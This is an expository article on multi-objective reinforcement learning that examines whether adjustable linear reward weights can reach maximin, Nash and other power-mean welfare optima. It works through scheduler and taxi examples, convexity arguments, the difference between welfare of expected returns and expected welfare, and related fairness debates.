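# Can adjustable linear weights reach maximin, Nash and other power-mean welfare optima?

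## What adjustable weights do, and what power-mean welfare asks for

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many systems affect several people, and what helps one may harm another, so multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each person, group or objective. The most common way to combine these rewards is a weighted sum. Some developers leave the weights adjustable after training, so that whoever deploys the system can shift it towards one party or another without retraining it.

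Welfare economics uses rules that, unlike a weighted sum, depend on how evenly people's gains are distributed. One such rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, and another maximizes the product of everyone's returns. A deployer who can adjust only weights, but wants the outcome that is best under one of these rules, needs to know whether any setting of the weights produces it.

### The weight dial

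A policy π is the rule a system uses to choose its actions in each situation. Person i's expected return under that policy, J_i(π), is the total reward that person collects over a run (usually with later rewards discounted), averaged over the run's random outcomes. The return vector J(π) = (J_1, ..., J_n) lists the expected returns of all n people.

Suppose a trained scheduler shares one machine between two users, Ana and Ben, and each user's return is the expected number of their jobs finished per day. Ben's jobs are shorter. Policy A puts Ben's jobs first and has the return vector (1, 4), one job for Ana and four for Ben. Policy B alternates between users and gives (2, 2). Policy C also favours Ben but leaves the machine idle part of the night, and gives (1, 2).

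The attainable set contains every return vector that the allowed policies can produce. Here it has three points. It would have more if the scheduler could toss a coin each morning to choose between A and B, and much of what follows depends on whether it can.

By the usual definition, given in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one policy dominates another if it leaves every party at least as well off and some party strictly better off. A dominates C, since Ana gets the same and Ben gets two more jobs. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The Pareto front consists of the return vectors that no attainable vector dominates, here (1, 4) and (2, 2).

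In linear scalarization, the deployer gives each person a weight w_i of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, and the system uses the policy with the largest weighted sum w_1 J_1 + ... + w_n J_n. With weight w on Ana and 1 − w on Ben, policy A scores w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 3w, and policy B scores 2 at every w. So A wins when w is below 2/3, B wins when w is above 2/3, and they tie at 2/3. C does not win at any weight. A weight dial is a control that sets w after training. In this example, however finely the dial can be adjusted, it can select only A or B.

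Weighted sums are popular in large part because they let any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm handle several rewards. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that weighting the final returns gives the same total as weighting the rewards at each step, so the rewards can be combined into one at each step. Products and minimums cannot be split across time steps in this way.

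A developer can make the weights adjustable by feeding them to the network as an extra input. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) describes one such algorithm, Envelope Q-learning, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019. During training, the algorithm samples many weight vectors, attaches each one to the description of the current situation, and teaches a single network to estimate each action's returns for whichever weights it receives. Changing the weights at deployment then changes the network's behaviour.

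### The power mean

Most of the welfare rules in this literature belong to one family. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, use it to score the winners of elections, and the same formula scores return vectors. For positive returns u_1, ..., u_n and an exponent p, the power mean is

M_p(u) = ((1/n)(u_1^p + ... + u_n^p))^(1/p).

At p = 1, M_p is the ordinary average, the utilitarian measure. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so M_0 is defined as the limit as p approaches 0, which is the geometric mean, (u_1 × ... × u_n)^(1/n). This is Nash welfare, and maximizing it is the same as maximizing the product of the returns. As p falls towards minus infinity, the smallest return increasingly dominates the sum, and M_p approaches the minimum. Maximizing the minimum is the maximin or egalitarian rule, which philosophers associate with John Rawls.

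Much of the fairness literature calls the same family α-fairness and uses a sum in place of a mean. It maximizes the sum of u_i^(1−α)/(1−α), or the sum of log u_i when α = 1. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, show how to turn this sum into a power mean with exponent p = 1 − α, so a larger α means a smaller p and more concern for those at the bottom. The table shows the scores of the scheduler's two efficient policies along the scale.

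| Exponent p | α | Rule | Score of (1, 4) | Score of (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Average | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | (no common name) | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Nash welfare | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | Harmonic mean | 1.6 | 2 |
| minus infinity | infinity | Maximin | 1 | 2 |

The equal vector scores 2 at every p, because the power mean of identical numbers is that number. The unequal vector's score drops as p falls, and the ranking reverses at p = 0, where the products 1 × 4 and 2 × 2 are equal. A deployer who moved p from slightly above zero to slightly below it would switch the scheduler from A to B. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) warns that in real applications a small change in p can sometimes lead to a dramatically different policy.

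The sum and the mean rank return vectors identically, but their values are on different scales. For α = 2, the sum gives (2, 2) a value of −1, whereas the power mean gives it a value of 2 jobs per day. This difference doesn't matter when welfare is the only thing to maximize, but if a developer adds a second term, such as a platform's revenue or a penalty for straying from an earlier policy, the scale affects the balance between the two terms. Tu and colleagues normalize α-fairness for this reason, because their objective adds a fairness measure over participants to the platform's own return.

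### Why p stops at 1

Moving from A to B takes two jobs from Ben and gives Ana one. Whether that exchange is worth making depends on p. Near a vector u, a small gain to Ana counts (u_Ben/u_Ana)^(1−p) times as much as the same gain to Ben. At (1, 4), that factor is 1 under the average, 4 under Nash welfare and 16 under the harmonic mean.

A transfer that loses nothing is a cleaner test. If half a job moves from Ben to Ana, (1, 4) becomes (1.5, 3.5). The average stays at 2.5, the product rises from 4 to 5.25 and the minimum rises from 1 to 1.5. The Pigou–Dalton principle requires such transfers to raise welfare, and Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026) note in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* that power means satisfy it for p below 1. (Under maximin, the score can also stay the same if the transfer doesn't go to the worst-off person.) The average, p = 1, is the borderline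 case, since these transfers never change it. When p is above 1, they lower the score, which at p = 2 falls from about 2.92 to about 2.69 in this example.

This property is called concavity. A function is concave if its value at the midpoint of two vectors is never below the average of its values at those vectors, and the power mean on positive vectors is concave for every p up to 1. For example, Nash welfare is 2 at both (1, 4) and (4, 1), and 2.5 at their midpoint, (2.5, 2.5). Concavity also makes optimization easier because, over a set without dents or gaps, a concave function has no local peaks lower than the highest one where a search could get stuck.

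Any optimum of a power mean with finite p is also on the Pareto front, because raising anyone's return raises M_p. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for costs and for any strictly increasing way of combining them. A maximin optimum may be off the Pareto front unless a tie-break rules out dominated vectors. For example, maximin gives (2, 2) and (2, 3) the same value, although the second dominates the first.

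### What the returns have to mean

The formula assumes positive returns. Without that assumption, losses of 2 and 3 would beat the scheduler's (1, 4), because their product is 6 rather than 4. A return of zero makes Nash welfare zero whatever the other person gets. *GTAlign* (2025) treats this as an advantage. It trains a language-model assistant on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's, so that neither side's gain can make up for a zero on the other. Sarkar and colleagues require only that expected rewards be non-negative, even if single outcomes are not, while Kim, Moondra and colleagues require every reward to be strictly positive.

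Adding a constant to make the numbers positive can change the ranking under Nash welfare. If everyone's return rises by 10, the vectors become (11, 14) and (12, 12), with products 154 and 144, so A wins where the two were previously tied. Choosing the zero point therefore requires a judgement about what counts as having nothing.

The rankings also depend on the units used for each person's returns. Suppose Ben's jobs turn out to be worth a quarter of Ana's, and the developer rescales his returns accordingly. A becomes (1, 1) and B becomes (2, 0.5). The average now favours B, by 1.25 to 1, and maximin favours A, by 1 to 0.5, so both rankings have reversed. A and B still tie on Nash welfare, because rescaling one person's returns multiplies every product by the same factor. Adjustable weights have the same problem as the average and maximin, since dividing Ben's returns by four has the same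 effect on a weighted sum as dividing his weight by four. Equal weights therefore treat Ana and Ben equally only after someone has settled that a unit of Ana's return is worth a unit of Ben's.

### Two claims that seem to conflict

Papers on fair reinforcement learning often start from the premise that linear weights are inadequate for fairness. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, a method for learning fair policies from a fixed dataset, write that linear scalarization "cannot capture" goals such as Nash welfare or max-min fairness. Siddique and colleagues object that a weighted sum may cut some users' returns deeply for the sake of overall efficiency. Experiments also offer some support. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) report that their method for Nash welfare outperformed both linear scalarization and mixtures of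 policies that were optimal for different weights. However, they averaged welfare over runs, which is not the same as taking the welfare of average returns. Such a comparison also tests only particular weights and training methods, so it cannot show that no weights would work.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that training with linear scalarization can reach any point on the Pareto front if policies may randomize. They attribute the contrary belief to a long-standing assumption, which they reject, that the attainable set has an irregular shape. If they are right, any power-mean optimum on the front should be reachable with some choice of weights.

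Part of the conflict comes from the word "capture", which can mean reproducing a welfare rule's whole ranking or only its optimum. No weights reproduce the Nash ranking of all return vectors. Nash welfare ranks (1, 4), (4, 1) and (2, 2) equally, but weights that rank the first two equally must be equal, and equal weights rank (2, 2) below both. A deployer only needs the weighted sum and the welfare rule to have the same optimum within one attainable set, which is possible even when the two functions differ almost everywhere.

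The rest of the conflict comes from running together three questions, which need separate names.

Lu and colleagues' claim is about *reach*, which is the question of whether suitable weights exist. Let J* be the return vector that the welfare rule would choose. Weights w reach J* if no attainable vector has a larger weighted sum than J*, with ties permitted. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) asks more generally whether an appropriate scalarization can find every Pareto optimal policy in a given class.

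Weights *select* J* if it is the only optimum under them. In the scheduler, a weight of 2/3 on Ana reaches B without selecting it, because A ties; a weight of 0.9 selects it. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a policy can mix two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The returns of every mixture add up to 1, so all mixtures tie under equal weights, including the even split that both maximin and Nash welfare would choose. Kim, Lee and colleagues similarly support their "cannot capture" claim by arguing that, with fixed weights, the linear problem may have several solutions, and these may differ in welfare. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) adds that, in practice, solving the problem once per weight vector finds only the deterministic policies on the front and misses the mixtures between them.

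*Control* is the question of whether the deployer can know which weights to set, and whether the system then behaves accordingly. Lu and colleagues say that in practice nobody knows how to find the weights for a point that requires a randomized policy, and that a tiny error in the weights leads to a different point. Even when no randomization is needed, weights that produce the right policy can later produce the wrong one. A deployer who wants the maximin outcome from the scheduler can set Ana's weight to 0.75 and get policy B. If Ben's jobs later become shorter still, so that policy A yields (1, 6), the switching point moves from 2/3 to 0.8 and the same setting now produces A. Policy B is still the maximin choice, because (2, 2) is better for the worst-off user, but the deployer would have to know both policies' new returns to see that the weight needs to go up.

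## Deciding whether welfare is applied before or after averaging

The scheduler's return vectors are averages over many days. A developer could apply a power mean to these averages, or could use it to calculate each day's welfare and then average the results. With a weighted sum, both procedures give the same number. With Nash welfare or maximin, they can favour different policies, and linear weights may be able to produce one of those policies but not the other.

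### The taxi example

Let G = (G_1, ..., G_n) be the returns, or total rewards, that n people collect in a single run. G varies from run to run, and its average is J. The *welfare of expected returns*, M_p(J), is found by averaging each person's return over runs and then applying the welfare function. The *expected welfare of returns*, the average of M_p(G), is found by applying the welfare function to each run's returns and then averaging over runs. The literature calls these scalarized expected returns (SER) and expected scalarized returns (ESR), respectively.

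Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give the example of a self-driving taxi that serves two neighbourhoods, here called east and west. It starts in the east with three time intervals before it must recharge. A ride takes one interval, and so does crossing to the other neighbourhood. The taxi can therefore complete (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) rides, where the first number counts rides in the east and the second counts rides in the west.

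With weight w on the east, these options score 3w, 1 and 2(1 − w). The larger of 3w and 2(1 − w) is always at least 1.2, its value at w = 0.4, where the two are equal. So no weights select (1, 1), although it is the only option with Nash welfare above zero.

Now suppose the taxi tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between three rides in the east and two in the west. Its expected returns are (1.5, 1), which have a higher Nash welfare than (1, 1). But each day one neighbourhood gets no rides, so the Nash welfare of every run is 0.

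| Policy | Expected returns | Nash welfare of expected returns | Expected Nash welfare of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| East only | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| West only | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| One ride in each | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | (1.5, 1) | 1.22 | 0 |

Adjustable linear weights can reach the coin toss that picks the east with probability 0.4, because at w = 0.4 the coin toss scores 1.2 and ties with both of the policies it mixes. They can't reach the balanced policy, which returns (1, 1). The coin toss has expected returns of (1.2, 1.2), which is more for both neighbourhoods, so the balanced policy isn't on the Pareto front of expected returns.

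### What the return vector leaves out

The expected welfare of returns depends on how outcomes are distributed across runs, which J doesn't include. Suppose a taxi does three rides in the east on a third of days, two in the west on half of days, and none on the rest. Its expected returns are (1, 1), the same as the balanced taxi's, but its expected Nash welfare is 0 rather than 1. The two taxis get the same score under any weights. In some tasks, weights may happen to reach the policy with the highest expected welfare, but this isn't guaranteed.

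The zeros in the taxi example sharpen the contrast but don't cause it. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh et al., 2026) describes a two-step task with three actions. Linear weights choose one of two actions, each with returns whose product is 9. The third action's returns have a product of 16, which is the best expected Nash welfare. An even mixture of the first two actions has expected returns with a product of 25, which is the best Nash welfare of expected returns.

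Averaging welfare over runs also makes the scale of the welfare function matter, even when welfare is the only thing to maximize. Suppose a policy gives two people (1, 1) or (9, 9) with equal probability. Its average geometric mean is 5, which is higher than the 4 from a guaranteed (4, 4). If the developer averages the logarithm of the geometric mean instead, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed (3, 3), so the guaranteed (4, 4) is better. Both people always get the same amount in this example, so the choice of scale doesn't affect fairness between them. A developer who maximizes expected welfare therefore also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

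### How long a run lasts

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, match the criterion to the period over which benefits and harms build up. A company that processes many videos each day cares about its average power use and speed, so the welfare of expected returns suits it. A patient goes through a course of treatment once and cares how it turns out, which calls for the expected welfare of returns. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, add rescue rovers and government budgets as examples of decisions that can't be repeated. Mertens and colleagues also discuss applying the utility function at every step. The injury from a car crash depends on the force of that impact, and many light bumps don't add up to one severe collision.

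What counts as a run is partly a choice. If the two neighbourhoods care about their total rides over a season of 100 days, the balanced taxi gives them (100, 100), for a Nash welfare of 100. The taxi that tosses a coin each morning gives them roughly (150, 100), and because luck mostly evens out over the season, its expected Nash welfare is about 122. The coin toss has an expected Nash welfare of zero when each day is a separate run, but over a season it beats the balanced policy under both criteria.

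Mertens and colleagues tested how much the criterion matters by simulating a month-long rota for three workers who handle toxic substances. When they applied the utility function to each month's total exposure, the learned rota kept all three workers near the safety threshold. When they applied it to expected totals, the rota mostly protected the two more skilled workers and sacrificed the least experienced one. This doesn't show that averaging first is generally worse for the worst-off, because the utility function was S-shaped. Once someone is far above the threshold, further exposure barely lowers utility, so giving up on one person can raise overall welfare. Power means with p at most 1 are concave and don't flatten out like this for people who are doing badly. The experiment also used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and only three random seeds.

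### Policies that need a memory

Under a weighted sum, what people have already received adds the same amount to the score of every available action, so a policy can ignore it. A policy can't generally ignore it when Nash welfare is applied within a run. Peng and colleagues consider a choice between future returns of (1, 1) and (10, 0). Taken alone, (1, 1) has the larger product. But if the run has already produced (0, 10), the totals would be (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is much better.

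*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with maximin. Chance first gives 4 to one of two people, and the agent then decides who gets another 4. If the agent remembers who was lucky, it can give the second 4 to the other person, and the minimum is 4 in every run. If it sees only the current state, it chooses wrongly half the time, and the expected minimum is 2. But if the agent without memory tosses a fair coin, its expected returns J are (4, 4), the same as those of the agent with memory, so a deployer looking only at J could not tell the two apart.

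The loss can grow with the number of people. In a similar task with n users, Fan and colleagues show that a policy without memory has an expected Nash welfare of at most 1/n, while one that tracks past rewards gets 1. When welfare is computed from expected returns, randomizing can often replace memory, because memoryless policies in standard discounted problems already produce a convex set of return vectors, as *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

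The usual remedy is to add each person's accrued reward to the description of the current situation. Vamplew and Foale point out that the system then needs reward signals for as long as it operates, even if it has stopped learning. This is easy in a video game but may be impractical for a robot whose rewards came from motion-capture equipment in a laboratory. They suggest training a model to estimate the rewards, but in their example the model would learn that the opening event is worth (2, 2) on average. The agent then couldn't tell who was lucky, and the expected minimum would fall back to 2. If it also had a route worth a guaranteed (3, 3), that route would now be better. They therefore recommend training the agent with estimated rewards if only those will be available after deployment.

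### What an ordinary reward function can express

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms expect a Markovian reward, a single number that depends only on the current state and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if a welfare rule ranks policies by their expected returns, a Markovian reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those returns. A Markovian reward therefore cannot reproduce maximin's ranking unless the same person is worst off under every policy.

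This leaves open whether some choice of weights makes the best policy optimal. Skalse and Abate note that any single deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal under some Markovian reward, though that reward need not be a weighted sum of people's rewards. They focus on the ranking because training in complex environments rarely finds the true optimum, so the reward should also rank suboptimal policies correctly. This is a fair concern about adjustable weights, because even if the right weights make the maximin policy optimal, two imperfect policies with the same weighted sum can treat the worst-off person very differently.

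A second theorem covers welfare within a run. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward has a total that equals the logarithm of another reward's total on every conceivable run. The same holds for the powers used in α-fairness. Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached in only one way and so determines the history.

Adding accrued rewards to the state relies on much the same exception. Kim, Suh and colleagues choose a function f, such as the logarithm or the square root, and reward the agent at each step with the increase in f of the running total. These rewards add up to f of the final total, so a standard algorithm can maximize its expected value. If the developer writes welfare as a sum of f(G_i) over people, its expected value is an equally weighted sum of everyone's expected f(G_i). Linear weights can therefore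 maximize the expected welfare of returns, but only if they are applied to these transformed returns instead of to J.

### Computing the optimum, and two experiments

Fan and colleagues prove that maximizing expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, so under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a good way to divide indivisible items among people, which was already known to be hard. They turn it into a task without chance, where each state presents one item, each action gives it to one person, and a person's return is the total value of what they receive. A good policy is then a good division. The welfare of expected returns is easier to maximize because a lottery can in effect split an item, and they cite an efficient method for it.

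Fan and colleagues also propose an algorithm called Welfare Q-learning. For each action in each state, it stores an estimate of every user's future return. It adds these estimates to what users have already received and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. Their proof that the estimates converge assumes that each update brings any two tables of estimates closer together. This assumption can fail near ties, where two almost identical tables can lead to different choices, such as (4, 1) and (1, 4). They don't claim that the resulting policy is optimal.

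Fan and colleagues simulated a taxi that served several routes, carrying one passenger at a time, and counted each route as a user. They searched for the linear weights that gave the highest Nash welfare. They also tried a rotation that followed the best policy for one user for a fixed number of steps before moving on to the next; the best number they found was 227. The rotation came fairly close to Welfare Q-learning on Nash welfare. The best linear weights had the lowest Nash welfare but the highest average return, because the taxi kept to the easiest routes. In a second environment, where an agent gathered gold, gems and swords that appeared at random places, the rotation did clearly worse than Welfare Q-learning, and linear weights led the agent to neglect one resource.

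These results fit the small taxi example and show that one fixed setting of the weights can do badly when welfare depends on what happens within a run. Each policy in the rotation is optimal when all the weight is on one user, so a deployer who can change the weights during a run can get balanced outcomes that no fixed setting provides. In the three-interval example, putting all the weight on the east for one ride and then all of it on the west produces (1, 1).

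Peng and colleagues later developed Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), which computes the best action for each combination of state, accrued rewards and time remaining. Its running time is manageable for a few users but grows exponentially with the number of users, so RAVI doesn't contradict the hardness result. The table gives average scores from their two-user taxi experiment, with welfare computed for each run.

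| Welfare rule | RAVI | Rotation | Welfare Q-learning | Equal linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean, p = 0.9 | 9.63 | 7.05 | 8.00 | 7.83 |
| Nash welfare | 7.56 | 6.41 | 5.34 | 0 |
| Maximin | 3.00 | 4.07 | 0.39 | 0 |

Equal weights do reasonably well near p = 1 but fall to zero at lower values of p. Peng and colleagues tried no other weights, so these zeros are weaker evidence against linear scalarization than Fan and colleagues' search. RAVI scores below the rotation on maximin, so it missed the optimum there, perhaps because Peng and colleagues rounded accrued rewards coarsely to save time. With five users, RAVI's expected Nash welfare was 2.31, compared with 1.18 for Welfare Q-learning and 0 for the rotation and equal weights.

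### One response or a whole group

For a language model, a run can consist of a single response. Suppose two groups of people rate every response. One model writes half its responses in a style that scores (9, 1) and the other half in a style that scores (1, 9). Another model always writes compromises that score (4, 4). If the developer averages each group's scores over responses before taking the power mean, the models get (5, 5) and (4, 4), and the first is better at every exponent p. If the developer takes the power mean of each response's scores before averaging, the compromises score higher under both Nash welfare (4 versus 3) and maximin (4 versus 1). The compromises are not optimal under any linear weights, since one of the other two styles always has a weighted average of at least 5.

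Computing welfare for each response makes sense when everyone gets the same response, such as a summary that a council publishes for all its residents. It also makes sense when the scores measure different qualities of one answer and a failure on any of them would spoil the answer. But if each response goes to only one user, this method counts the ratings of people who never see it. In that case, a developer who wants the assistant to serve both groups well can measure each group's expected reward on its own members' questions and apply the power mean to those expected rewards.

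Applying welfare before averaging also makes training easier. The developer can compute the power mean of a response's scores as soon as the response is finished, so any standard algorithm can use it as the reward, as GTAlign does. The power mean of groups' expected rewards can't be computed from a single response, because the value of a better answer for one group depends on how well the model serves that group in its other responses.

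Memory becomes a problem again in long conversations. If welfare depends on how the whole conversation went for each party, the best next reply depends on how well each has done so far. The model can read the earlier messages, but it would still need to estimate how each party would have scored them.

### Equal chances and equal outcomes

Choosing between the two criteria also means taking a position in an old dispute about fairness. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if every individual maximizes expected utility, society does the same, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Skalse and Abate describe their first theorem as an analogue of this result.

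In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's rule. Suppose Ana and Ben would benefit equally from a good that only one of them can have. Giving it to Ana and tossing a coin for it produce the same expected total welfare, so Harsanyi's rule treats the two options as equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a chance.

His objection also counts against the expected welfare of returns. A taxi that goes east every day and a taxi that tosses a coin both have an expected Nash welfare of 0, although the coin gives the west a real chance of service. The welfare of expected returns is higher for the taxi that tosses a coin. But it also treats a coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) as exactly as good as a certain (1, 1), even though the toss always leaves someone with nothing. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they don't want to call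 a policy fair if it is unfair in every run.

Harsanyi replied that public decisions should meet standards of rationality at least as strict as those for private ones, and in expected utility theory a lottery between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either of them. The philosopher John Broome suggested that if denying Ben a chance wrongs him, that wrong is part of what happens to him and belongs in the description of the outcome. For a developer, this would mean including fair treatment in the rewards.

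Another objection to valuing chances is that the reason for tossing the coin remains after it lands. If the coin comes up east and the taxi then recalculates the Nash welfare of expected returns for the rest of the day, going east scores 0 and tossing again scores 1.22, so the taxi would keep tossing forever. A developer who uses the welfare of expected returns therefore has to make the system stick to the policy it chose at the start.

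Expected Nash welfare and expected maximin give a lottery the same score as blatant favouritism when every possible outcome leaves someone with nothing, as in Diamond's example, so the welfare of expected returns is the better guide in such cases. The case for expected welfare is much stronger when a balanced outcome is available and people will live through only one run.

Kim, Suh and colleagues' framework also allows a combination of the two, in which the developer transforms each run's returns, averages them, and then applies a welfare function to the averages. Suppose we take the square root of each neighbourhood's daily rides, average over days, and then apply Nash welfare. One ride in each neighbourhood scores 1, the fair coin scores 0.78, and going east every day scores 0. This ranking is consistent with both Diamond's intuition and the preference for a certain equal outcome. Taking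 square roots also means the dial can select the balanced policy. The three original options become about (1.73, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.41), and any weight on the east between about 0.29 and 0.58 selects (1, 1).

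## Checking whether the attainable returns form a convex set

A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. When welfare depends only on expected returns, a convex attainable set guarantees that some linear weights reach the best policy. The scheduler's three return vectors are isolated points, so they don't form a convex set. The attainable set becomes convex if the scheduler may choose at random each morning, with any probabilities, because its expected returns can then be any point in the triangle whose corners are those three vectors.

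### Why convexity is enough

Let W be a concave welfare function that never falls when someone gains and always rises when everyone gains. Every power mean with p at most 1 qualifies, including maximin. Let J* be an attainable return vector with the highest welfare. If the attainable set is convex, J* also has the largest weighted sum in the set for some nonnegative weights that are not all zero.

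1. Collect every return vector, attainable or not, that has higher welfare than J*. This "better set" is convex, because W is concave: a mixture of two vectors that beat J* has at least the average of their welfare, so it beats J* too.
2. No attainable vector is in the better set, since J* has the highest attainable welfare. A flat boundary can always separate two convex sets that share no point. The boundary is a line for two people, a plane for three and a hyperplane in general. In algebra, there are weights w, not all zero, and a number c such that the weighted sum is at most c for every attainable vector and at least c for every better one.
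3. J* lies on this boundary. It is attainable, so its weighted sum is at most c. Adding a tiny amount to everyone's return turns J* into a better vector, whose sum is at least c. As that amount shrinks to zero, the sum approaches that of J*, which must therefore equal c. No attainable vector has a larger sum.
4. No weight is negative. Raising one person's return in a better vector gives another better vector. If that person's weight were negative, a large enough raise would push the sum below c, which step 2 rules out.

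If the scheduler can toss coins, its highest Nash welfare comes from an even mixture of A and B, which returns (1.5, 3), with a product of 4.5. The boundary is the line 2u_Ana + u_Ben = 6, which passes through A, B and the mixture. Every vector with a product above 4.5 lies beyond this line. A weight of 2/3 on Ana therefore reaches the Nash optimum, although A and B tie with the mixture at that weight.

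On a convex attainable set, weights reach the optimum even if W is not concave, as long as W rises when everyone gains. This is because in step 1 we could instead collect only the vectors that are better than J* for everyone, and that set is always convex. If W is concave, the boundary also separates J* from every outcome with higher welfare, so we can calculate the weights from W.

The attainable set doesn't have to be exactly convex either, as long as for every mixture of attainable vectors, some attainable vector is at least as good for everyone. If no weights reach J*, some mixture of attainable vectors must be strictly better than J* for everyone, because otherwise steps 2 to 4 would produce weights that reach it. Developers can test whether such a mixture exists.

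### When a weight has to be zero

The proof allows zero weights, and a weighted sum ignores any objective whose weight is zero. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, two actions return (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7), and they tie when all the weight is on the first objective. (0.8, 0.7) dominates (0.8, 0.2), but (0.8, 0.2) is still *weakly Pareto optimal*, meaning that no attainable vector is strictly better on every objective.

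For finite tasks with randomized policies, Qiu and colleagues prove that non-negative weights reach exactly the weakly Pareto optimal policies, and that strictly positive weights reach exactly the Pareto optimal ones. A deployer who keeps every weight above zero can therefore reach any Pareto optimal policy and will never get a dominated one.

This result relies on the attainable set having flat sides. Suppose instead that Ana's and Ben's attainable returns fill a disc of radius 1 around (1, 3). The maximin point is (2, 3), where Ana gets as much as she can, and linear weights reach it only if Ben's weight is zero. Avoiding zero loses little in practice, since weights of 0.9 on Ana and 0.1 on Ben give about (1.99, 3.11). Nash welfare and other power means with finite p never need a zero weight when returns are positive, because a gain to any person raises these welfare measures at a positive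 rate.

### Policies that may randomize

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A stochastic policy may choose its actions at random, with fixed probabilities for each state. To see why such policies produce a convex set of returns, we can describe a policy by its state-action frequencies:

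x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γ^t × P(the system is in state s and takes action a at step t),

where γ is the discount factor. This is the share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Person i's expected return is the sum of x(s, a) r_i(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, so returns are linear in the frequencies.

The frequencies have to be non-negative and consistent with the task. For each state s',

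the sum over a of x(s', a) = (1 − γ) μ(s') + γ × the sum over s and a of P(s' | s, a) x(s, a),

where μ(s') is the probability of starting in s'. In words, time spent in a state comes from starting there or arriving from elsewhere. These equations are linear, so if two sets of frequencies satisfy them, their average does too. Any solution also corresponds to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. The frequencies therefore form a convex set, and so do the returns.

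Lu and colleagues give this argument as a second proof of their convexity result, and credit the underlying fact about frequencies to a 1983 work by Kallenberg. Earlier researchers had proved convexity for policies that change over time and for lotteries over deterministic policies. Lu and colleagues show that it also holds for single stochastic policies that stay fixed over time and don't depend on the outcome of a lottery.

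Averaging frequencies is different from averaging action probabilities. Suppose one policy spends 90% of its time in some state and another spends 10% there. A single policy that matches a fair coin toss between the two has to follow the first policy's choice in that state 90% of the time.

Lu and colleagues illustrate their results with a task that has two states, two actions in each state, and a discount factor of 0.5. Every action leads to either state with equal probability. The table shows the expected returns from the first state for the four deterministic policies and one randomized policy.

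| Policy | Returns | Product | Minimum | Weight on the first objective that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | (4, 8.5) | 34 | 4 | Below 1/6 |
| Deterministic | (6.5, 8) | 52 | 6.5 | Between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| Deterministic | (12.5, 2) | 25 | 2 | Above 1/2 |
| Deterministic | (10, 2.5) | 25 | 2.5 | None |
| Randomized | (7.25, 7.25) | 52.6 | 7.25 | None (ties at 1/2) |

The randomized policy is optimal under both Nash welfare and maximin. In the first state, it departs from the (6.5, 8) policy with probability 1/8. A weight of exactly 1/2 reaches it, as the theorem implies.

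*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* shows that in a finite discounted task where any state can be the starting state, the attainable set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each of its corners comes from a deterministic policy. Except in coincidental cases, the policies for neighbouring corners on the front differ in only one state's action. In the table, the policies for (4, 8.5) and (6.5, 8) differ only in the second state, and those for (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) differ only in the first. With two people, a policy therefore seldom has to randomize in more than one state to produce the return vector that is best under a welfare rule.

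### Training with a KL penalty

Developers of language models usually train with KL regularization, which penalizes the model for departing from a reference policy. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026), which presents a method for spacing weight settings along the front, analyses the case where the developer subtracts the same penalty, with strength β, from every objective. These regularized objectives are strictly concave in the state-action frequencies, provided that the system visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, although they are generally not concave in the action probabilities. Researchers call this hidden convexity because the usual formulation minimizes costs, and negating a concave function makes it convex.

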